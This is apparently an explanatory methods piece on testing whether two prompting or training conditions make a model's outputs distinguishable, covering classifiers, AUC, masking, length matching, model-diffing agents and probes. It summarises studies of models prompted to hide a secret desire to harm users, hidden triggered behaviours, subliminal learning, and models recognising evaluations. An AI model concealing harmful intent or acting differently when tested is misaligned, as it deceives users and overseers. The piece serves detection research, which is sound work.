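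Groups of responses can't be separable, however, if single responses are completely inseparable. Marcussen and colleagues cite a classic argument that if no circuit of a given size has an advantage above δ on one response, none has an advantage above kδ on k independent responses. If a feasible classifier is right about groups of 30 responses 90% of the time, its advantage is 0.8. Some classifier of similar size must then have an advantage of at least 0.8/30 on single responses, which is an accuracy of at least 51.3%. Detecting such a small advantage would take thousands of test cases, so an experiment on single responses can easily miss it.

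### Repeated samples of one question

The threshold rule needs k independent responses, which the company can get by drawing questions at random and asking each one once. The questions may also come from a fixed list, as long as t is the average difference over the list. Each response then comes from a different pair of distributions. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the total variation distance in this case, accurate up to constant factors.

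Repeated responses to one question are independent only when that question is held fixed. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always gives the cautious answer to some questions and never to others, and that the review sentence raises the share of questions that get the cautious answer from 45% to 55%. Asking one random question 600 times would then produce the same answer 600 times, so the classifier's accuracy would stay at 55%.

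The company's questions are less extreme. Under the variances assumed earlier, the correlation between answers to the same question is about 0.36. If the 600 responses were 15 answers to each of 40 questions, the design effect would be 1 + 14 × 0.36, or about 6, and the responses would give about as much information as 100 independent ones. The accuracy would be about 84% instead of 99%. A classifier trained on those 40 questions could do better by learning how often each one usually gets a cautious answer, but its accuracy would apply only to those questions.

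### Detecting a hidden intention

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, October 2026) shows how much the choice of classifier matters. Cloud and colleagues had found that when a model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists can come to prefer owls too, although the numbers have no visible connection with owls. Amram asked whether anything can detect such a signal directly.

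In the main comparison, both generators were the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. One had a system prompt that gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told it that it had no opportunity to do so and should act helpful, harmless and honest. The other had only its default instructions. Each answered 300 everyday moral dilemmas four times, in two or three sentences. Amram then removed answers with suspicious words, and a judge model removed any that seemed harmful or odd. About 1,030 answers remained from each generator.

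Amram scored the answers with Olmo's *base model*, the version that has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. The base model reads a short description of an assistant, then the question, and assigns a probability to the answer. For answer x to question q, the score is

Λ(x) = log P(x | description of a secretly harmful assistant, q) − log P(x | neutral description, q).

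A positive score means the answer is more probable under the first description. Amram added up the scores in each group of k answers, one to each of k different questions. Both generators answered the same questions.

The *prompted classifiers* were GPT-4.1 and Olmo 3 Instruct itself. Each saw both system prompts, a question and an answer, and chose which assistant had written the answer. Their score was the difference between the log probabilities of the two choices, averaged over both orders and added up in the same way. Amram also had Olmo 3 Instruct calculate how probable each answer was under the two real system prompts. Apart from the effect of the filtering, no other score can separate the generators better than this one.

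The table shows the AUC for this comparison and for two that used lists of numbers:

| Comparison | Real prompts, 1 answer | Base model, 1 | Base model, 10 | Base model, 30 | GPT-4.1 prompted, 30 | Olmo prompted, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or default | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Love of owls or trains | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Love of owls or eagles | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

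The base model's AUC rises with the number of answers roughly as it would if each answer were independent evidence. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, an AUC of 0.62 for one answer would rise to 0.83 for ten answers and 0.95 for 30.

An experimenter who had only the prompted classifiers would have found no sign of the secret desire, even in groups of 30 answers, although the distributions were far apart. An AUC of 0.97 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.75, by a formula that Chakraborty and colleagues use, so the best possible classifier would be right about a single answer at least 87% of the time. Amram got a nearly perfect score by using the Olmo model's probabilities, but a useless one by asking the same weights for a judgement.

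A score near 0.5 is also imprecise here. When Amram shuffled the labels within each question, the AUC of the base model's scores for groups of 30 ranged from roughly 0.35 to 0.65. The 300 dilemmas make only ten separate groups of 30, so the groups overlap heavily. GPT-4.1's score of 0.48 is compatible with either no ability or a modest one.

An AUC far below 0.5 is evidence of a difference. In another comparison, between instructions to love owls and default instructions, the two prompted classifiers scored 0.02 and 0.21 on groups of 30 number lists. They separated the lists well but attached the wrong labels. Adding up scores strengthens consistent mistakes as well as correct tendencies, and someone without labelled examples couldn't tell whether the labels were right or reversed.

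Despite the base model's AUC of 0.94, using its scores to make decisions requires a threshold. For groups of 30 answers, the point of even odds was at a score of about 11, not at the natural choice of zero. Amram could correct this with labelled answers generated under the same two prompts, but a correction from another model or comparison failed. The 0.94 is also weak evidence that the base model recognises *harm*, because a description that mentioned only "a hidden intention" did equally well. The AUC of 0.88 in a comparison with a generator whose hidden intention was to be the user's friend is better evidence.

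Amram tested only two families of 7-billion-parameter models, and put the intentions in a prompt instead of training them into the model. The base model also needs a list of possible intentions to compare. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that works without such a list. It searches for the system prompt that makes a set of outputs most probable, and recovers an approximation of the real prompt.

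### What a claim of separability must state

A claim that "the conditions are separable" or "the outputs are indistinguishable" is incomplete without the details below. The second column describes Amram's main result, and the third describes an invented result for model A and the review sentence.

| Detail | Secret harm or default | Baseline or review sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Olmo 3 base model comparing two descriptions | Logistic regression |
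| Input features | Probability of the answer, given the question | Word counts of the response, without the question |
| Training size | None | 320 responses to 32 questions |
| Responses per decision | 30, from different questions | 1 |
| Question split | No training; same questions for both generators | Eight unseen questions in each of five rounds |
| Result and interval | AUC 0.94, standard error 0.02 | Accuracy 56%, 95% interval 48% to 64% |

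The company should choose the number of responses per decision to suit the purpose. A customer who reads one answer needs to know the classifier's accuracy on single responses, while an auditor who can collect hundreds needs to know its accuracy on large groups. The company's 40 questions make only five separate groups of eight, so the company could learn little about accuracy on groups without writing more questions.

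When the interval includes 50%, as it does here, the company should also report the smallest true accuracy that the test had an 80% chance of detecting. With a standard error of 4 points and a one-sided test, that is about 60%. The company could then write that logistic regression on word counts, trained on 320 responses, did not reliably separate single responses to new questions, and that the test had less than an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy below 60%. An equivalence test could support a stronger statement, but only about this classifier's accuracy.

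## Finding out what makes the conditions separable

Suppose a classifier recognises the review condition in model A's responses 90% of the time. A remark about reviewers could be enough, even if the advice is unchanged. So could longer responses, more bullet points or a stock opening phrase.

### Length and other surface features

The easiest check is to train a second classifier on only the number of words in each response. If it is right 85% of the time, the 90% accuracy from the full text is weak evidence that the conditions differ in anything other than length.

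Other simple features need the same check. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes responses in five grades from cold to warm. A classifier that used only word count assigned 23.6% of them to the correct grade, close to the 20% expected from guessing if the grades are equally common. With seven features, including counts of characters, sentences, punctuation marks and pronouns, accuracy was 43.1%, so a length check alone would have missed most of the separability. Some of these features may also be part of the warmth the researchers wanted to produce, since a warm response probably uses "you" and "we" more often.

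*Judging by the Cover* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of truthfulness, where true answers tend to be longer and contain more negation and hedging. The researchers had a language model write new pairs of answers with these cues reversed, so the false answer was the long, hedged one. A classifier that detects truth should do equally well on these pairs, while one that relies on the cues will tend to choose the false answer.

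### Masking the words of the condition

In the invented case, 80% of model A's responses with the review sentence mention the review, and none of its baseline responses do. A rule that labels responses "review sentence" if they mention the review and "baseline" if they don't is right about all the baseline responses and 80% of the others, which gives the accuracy of 90%.

The company uses the training questions to list the words and phrases that refer to the review. It then removes them from every response and trains a new classifier on what is left. The old classifier had learned to look for those words, so it would now label nearly everything "baseline" and be right about half the time, even if the responses still differed in other ways. The company also has to avoid leaving visible gaps, because a row of asterisks in place of each mention would reveal the condition as reliably as the words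 did.

The new classifier is right 54% of the time on the masked text. With a standard error of 4 points, as in the earlier example, the 95% interval runs from 46% to 62%, so there is no reliable evidence of any difference beyond the mentions. The company can still claim that the sentence changes model A's responses, because the 90% applies to the text that customers read, and that the original classifier relied mostly on the mentions.

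The advice may still have changed despite that result. If the sentence raises the share of cautious answers from 55% to 62%, a classifier given only the recommendation would be right 53.5% of the time (½ + ½ × 0.07). An accuracy of 54% is therefore about what the company should expect if this effect is real and nothing else differs. The classifier is too imprecise to confirm such an effect, so the company has to rely on its main measure.

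### Matching on length

If the length-only classifier beats chance, the company can test whether responses of similar length still differ, for example by comparing them within length bands. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) found that people who asked for advice in prompts that articulated little for their length got worse responses. Token count alone identified these prompts with an AUC of 0.87, so prompt length could have been the cause. The researchers divided the prompts into five bands by length, and these prompts still got worse responses in every band.

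Another method is to keep only closely matched pairs. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tested classifiers that use a model's activations to distinguish model-written summaries from human ones. Restricting the test to the pairs closest in length, which differed by fewer than 22 characters, hardly affected performance.

A third method is to remove the part of the classifier's score that length predicts. When Amram did this for the hidden-intention scores, the AUC for recognising a secret desire to harm from a single answer fell only from 0.62 to 0.61. The AUC for distinguishing ordinary text by a model told to love owls from text by the same model without that instruction fell further, from 0.88 to 0.81, so length explained some of the difference between the two.

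Cutting every response to the same number of characters removes differences in length only if the responses are at least that long. In one part of Żatuchin's data, a storage fault had left Gemini's answers with a median length of 104 characters, compared with 1,894 for GPT-5.2. A limit of 800 characters would not remove that difference, so Żatuchin also repeated the tests on complete answers only. How many answers this excludes depends on the definition of "complete". In a set of questions about Christmas gifts, 9.2% of Gemini's answers were incomplete by one definition and 39.4% by a stricter one.

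Matching also changes what the company is testing. If the review sentence makes responses longer by adding caveats, comparing responses of equal length removes part of that sentence's effect. The matched responses may also differ in other ways, because a review response as short as the baseline ones is probably unusual. The company should report the matched result alongside the original one.

### Rewriting and placebo words

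The company can remove stock phrases and formatting by having another model rewrite every response in the same plain style, without telling that model which condition each response came from. It then trains a new classifier on the rewritten text, as Sun and colleagues did with their paraphrases and summaries. The company should mask telltale phrases before rewriting, because the rewriter could turn "this will be reviewed" into "someone will check this", which masking might then miss. If accuracy remains high, the difference probably lies in the content or its order. If accuracy falls to chance, the rewriter may have removed the caveats that were the real effect, so people should compare some responses before and after rewriting.

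The last check needs new data. The company runs a placebo condition with a sentence such as "Customers can read reviews of this service online", which contains the word "review" but no announcement that anyone will check the answers. If model A mentions reviews just as often, it is repeating words from its prompt. If a classifier still separates the two conditions after masking, something other than those words must differ.

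In Amram's results for ordinary text, the AUC for a single answer was 0.88 when the owl prompt was compared with no prompt, and 0.61 when it was compared with a prompt to love trains. Much of the original difference therefore seems to come from having a prompt of that kind. The AUC against the train prompt rose to 0.96 for groups of 30 answers, so a difference specific to owls remained. With lists of numbers, however, the train prompt was easier to distinguish from the owl prompt than no prompt was (0.62 against 0.54), so a placebo doesn't always make the task harder.

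### Searching for unexpected differences

All these checks require the experimenter to suspect a particular feature. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a way to generate the suspects and test them. It compares a model with a modified version of itself in six steps:

1. Group a large collection of prompts into contexts, each covering one topic or type of behaviour.
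2. Have both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings.
3. Divide the prompts in each context into two sets, one for forming a hypothesis and one for testing it.
4. Show a strong language model about 20 responses from each model, and ask it to describe one difference in content.
5. Give that description to a second language model, together with a single response from the test set, and have it score from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the original model. It doesn't know which model wrote the response.
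6. Test whether the original model's responses tend to get higher scores, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method to all the hypotheses from that collection of prompts.

The last step uses the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic is the AUC on a different scale. If a hypothesis is useless, the AUC for N scored responses has a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of about 1/√(3N). With 120 responses, the standard error is 0.053, and the strictest Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for 135 hypotheses requires an AUC of 0.68, which is 3.37 standard errors above the mean. With 400 responses, an AUC of 0.60 is enough. The threshold is lower when many hypotheses pass.

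Pope and colleagues first tried the method on known differences. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as one of 36 personas, such as someone interested in music or a believer in Hinduism, and compared it with the same model without that instruction. They looked only at the 35 contexts that were about other personas, and repeated the test four times for each persona. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, with an AUC of 0.94. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, but only 65% of contexts produced such a hypothesis.

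About a third of the hypotheses therefore passed without naming the cause of the difference. They still predicted which model wrote a response, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the hypotheses that named the cause.

They then studied three real changes. DeepSeek had trained a version of Llama 3.1 on reasoning written by its R1 model. Pope and colleagues themselves edited ten facts in Llama 3, and the third model was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs:

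| Change | Statements of attitudes and traits (135 hypotheses) | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The version trained on reasoning was more likely to identify itself as an AI without personal goals and to reject harmful statements. The edited model often drifted into politics involving Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had changed the answer to a question about where someone lived to Tirana, the capital of Albania, which may partly explain this. A conventional test based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change in the edited model.

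The model trained to forget Harry Potter more often left sentences unfinished or completed them vaguely. This effect was weak, with an average AUC of 0.59, even though Pope and colleagues used 400 scored responses per hypothesis for this model and only 120 for the one trained on reasoning. When they replaced the scoring model with Gemini or GPT-5-nano, almost no hypotheses about the Harry Potter model passed. The number that passed fell by about half for the edited model and changed much less for the model trained on reasoning.

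They take the zero in the table as evidence that the method does not produce false differences. Comparing a model with itself would be a stronger test, because the two versions of Llama 2 did differ and nobody knows by how much.

The hypotheses also tend to combine several features, because a longer description gives the scoring model more to use. One was that the original Llama 3.1 digresses, contradicts itself and sometimes endorses problematic statements, while the other version reasons step by step and states its ethical limits. The scoring model could have distinguished the responses by the step-by-step style alone. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothesis can pass even if some of its clauses are wrong, so an experimenter interested in the ethical claim has to test it separately.

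### Agents that compare two models

Methods that use a fixed set of prompts can miss behaviour that those prompts rarely bring out. One such method, in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), uses a language model to describe how two models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts differ, then groups the descriptions into hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that write their own prompts instead. Each agent starts with one example prompt and has ten turns. In each turn, it can request up to five responses per prompt from both models. The agent is instructed to assume that the models are identical, try to disprove any pattern it finds, and report "no difference" if no pattern holds up.

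The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different example prompt each time. One reported finding was that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne", while Gemini 2.5 Flash used a variety of names. The team checked some of these findings and says they held up.

For a null test, the team gave the agent two copies of the same model. The team describes the rate of false findings as low and expects that having separate agents propose and test hypotheses would reduce it substantially. Even a 5% rate would produce two or three false findings in 50 runs. The agent also tests its idea on prompts it chooses itself, whereas Pope and colleagues use prompts that played no part in forming the hypothesis.

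The team also tested the agent on models with a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French when the prompt is under 30 words. The software inserted the instruction only when its trigger was present, because a system prompt can change other responses too. The agent was better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. In one test, a model switched to British spelling when the prompt contained spelling errors, but none of the 50 example prompts contained any. The agent instead reported a difference in whether the model called itself Gemini. It got no points, although the score doesn't show whether that difference was real.

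In a more revealing failure, the agent did not discover that researchers had trained a version of Gemma 2 to assume that its user is a woman. It reported instead that the trained model wrote shorter, plainer responses and was less likely to mention that it was an AI. Spot checks suggested that several of these differences were real. A reader of the post pointed out that the training examples differed in style from Gemma's usual responses. An obvious side effect of the training had apparently hidden the intended effect. The reader suggested preserving Gemma's usual style by fine-tuning it on responses it had written itself when told that the user is a woman.

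An experimenter can use the agent and the fixed method together. The agent can look for rare behaviour, and the experimenter can then test its hypothesis on fresh prompts, with a sample size and measure chosen in advance.

### A detectable difference can be small

The agents also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended its responses with an extra line break and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite didn't. If that is always true, a classifier could separate the two models perfectly by looking at the last character, but few users would notice or care.

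Standardised effect sizes can mislead in a similar way. For a paired comparison, researchers often report

d_z = mean of the differences / standard deviation of the differences.

Suppose the review sentence raises a seven-point caution rating by about 0.1 on every question, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05. Then d_z is 2, which is large because the effect is consistent across questions. But if the ratings themselves vary between questions with a standard deviation of 1, the sentence has moved them by only a tenth of that.

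Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report both measures for their simulated employees. They divided the average change in the answers first by the standard deviation of the changes, and then by the standard deviation of real people's answers:

| Detail changed in the profile | Average size of d_z | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Education | 0.70 | 0.33 |
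| Gender | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Repeating the same prompts gave an average d_z of about 0.09. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest d_z for gender, at 0.40, but its answers shifted by only 0.10 human standard deviations. Someone who saw only the d_z of 0.40 could conclude that gender had a substantial effect.

The number of samples per question also affects d_z. Under the variances assumed earlier, the 7-point effect on model A has a d_z of 0.26 with five samples per question and 0.43 with 20. With unlimited samples it would be 0.70. The effect on customers is the same in all three cases, so the company should report percentage points.

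Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also trained a classifier to tell the simulated employees from real ones. Its median AUC across the 37 models was 0.99. Even for MiniMax M3, the model whose answers were most like real people's on their combined measure, the AUC was 0.98. The simulated employees used a narrower range of the answer scale, which may have helped the classifier identify them. A researcher who wants to know the direction of an effect may be able to tolerate the narrower range, but one who needs realistic variation can't.

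### Internal states and behaviour

Researchers with access to a model's activations can also train a classifier, usually called a probe, on those activations. A probe would probably recognise the review condition easily, because the model computes its activations from a prompt that contains the review sentence. This would not show that the sentence affects the answers. In Kaplan's study, an internal measurement changed steadily with the share of harmful training data, while behaviour with reasoning turned on barely changed at shares up to 75%.

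Comparisons of internal features can also give false results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, warns that when a feature seems to exist in only one of two models, that difference is a hypothesis that needs further testing. Even if a fine-tuned model has a feature associated with confessing faults, it may not use that feature when it responds.

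In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use and whether the distinction shows in what they write. They tested six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using 16 pairs of prompts in which one version suggested a real user and the other an evaluator. At each layer of a model, they averaged the difference between the activations for the two versions to get a direction. They then scored each new prompt by the position of its activations along that direction.

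They then compared 100 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, with 100 real user prompts from WildChat. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 for every model. When they replaced the trained directions with random ones, the AUC stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

The random control is weaker than it looks, because the average AUC over many random directions has to be close to 0.5 whatever the prompts are. A random direction is as likely as its exact opposite, and the AUCs of the two add up to 1. The spread of AUCs across individual random directions would be more informative. The control also can't rule out that the trained direction responds to some other difference between MASK and WildChat prompts, such as topic, style or length.

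*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested this explanation by varying a prompt's format and context separately. Probes trained in the usual way, on test questions and ordinary chats, mostly followed the format. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), training on pairs that separate format from context recovers a real signal about context. Heidari and colleagues built their probe from matched pairs, which makes format a less likely explanation for their result. But in one model, Nemotron, averaging the probe score over all the tokens in a prompt gave a direction whose meaning reversed between benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with a general representation of being tested.

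Heidari and colleagues sampled three outputs for each of 1,000 MASK prompts to see whether the models' outputs showed awareness of a test. GPT-5.4 scored them from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for changing the answer because of it. Depending on the model, between 93.9% and 99.8% of outputs scored 0. The correlation between the probe's score and GPT-5.4's was below 0.19 for every model and layer, and for four of the six models it was no higher than with random directions. But so few outputs scored above 0 that the correlation could not have been high. If 6% of outputs score above 0, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would reach a correlation of only about 0.4.

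When the researchers added the direction to the activations while the model was responding, the average score rose by up to 1.5 points for the smaller Qwen3 model, but only by about 0.2 for the larger Olmo 3 model. A direction can therefore affect a model's output when researchers amplify it, even if its ordinary level hardly predicts that output.

The low rate of stated awareness also depends on the judge's instructions. With a looser scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave positive scores to 57–67% of outputs from the versions of Olmo 3 trained as assistants, compared with 3–6% under the original instructions. The researchers read 80 outputs that scored 0 on the original scale and at least 75 on the looser one, and only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation. Most of the others were about following instructions or playing a role, so the original scale is more credible here.

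Both scales measure whether a model mentions being tested. Heidari and colleagues did not use MASK's own honesty scores, so their study does not show whether a model that internally distinguishes a test from ordinary use answers more honestly during the test.
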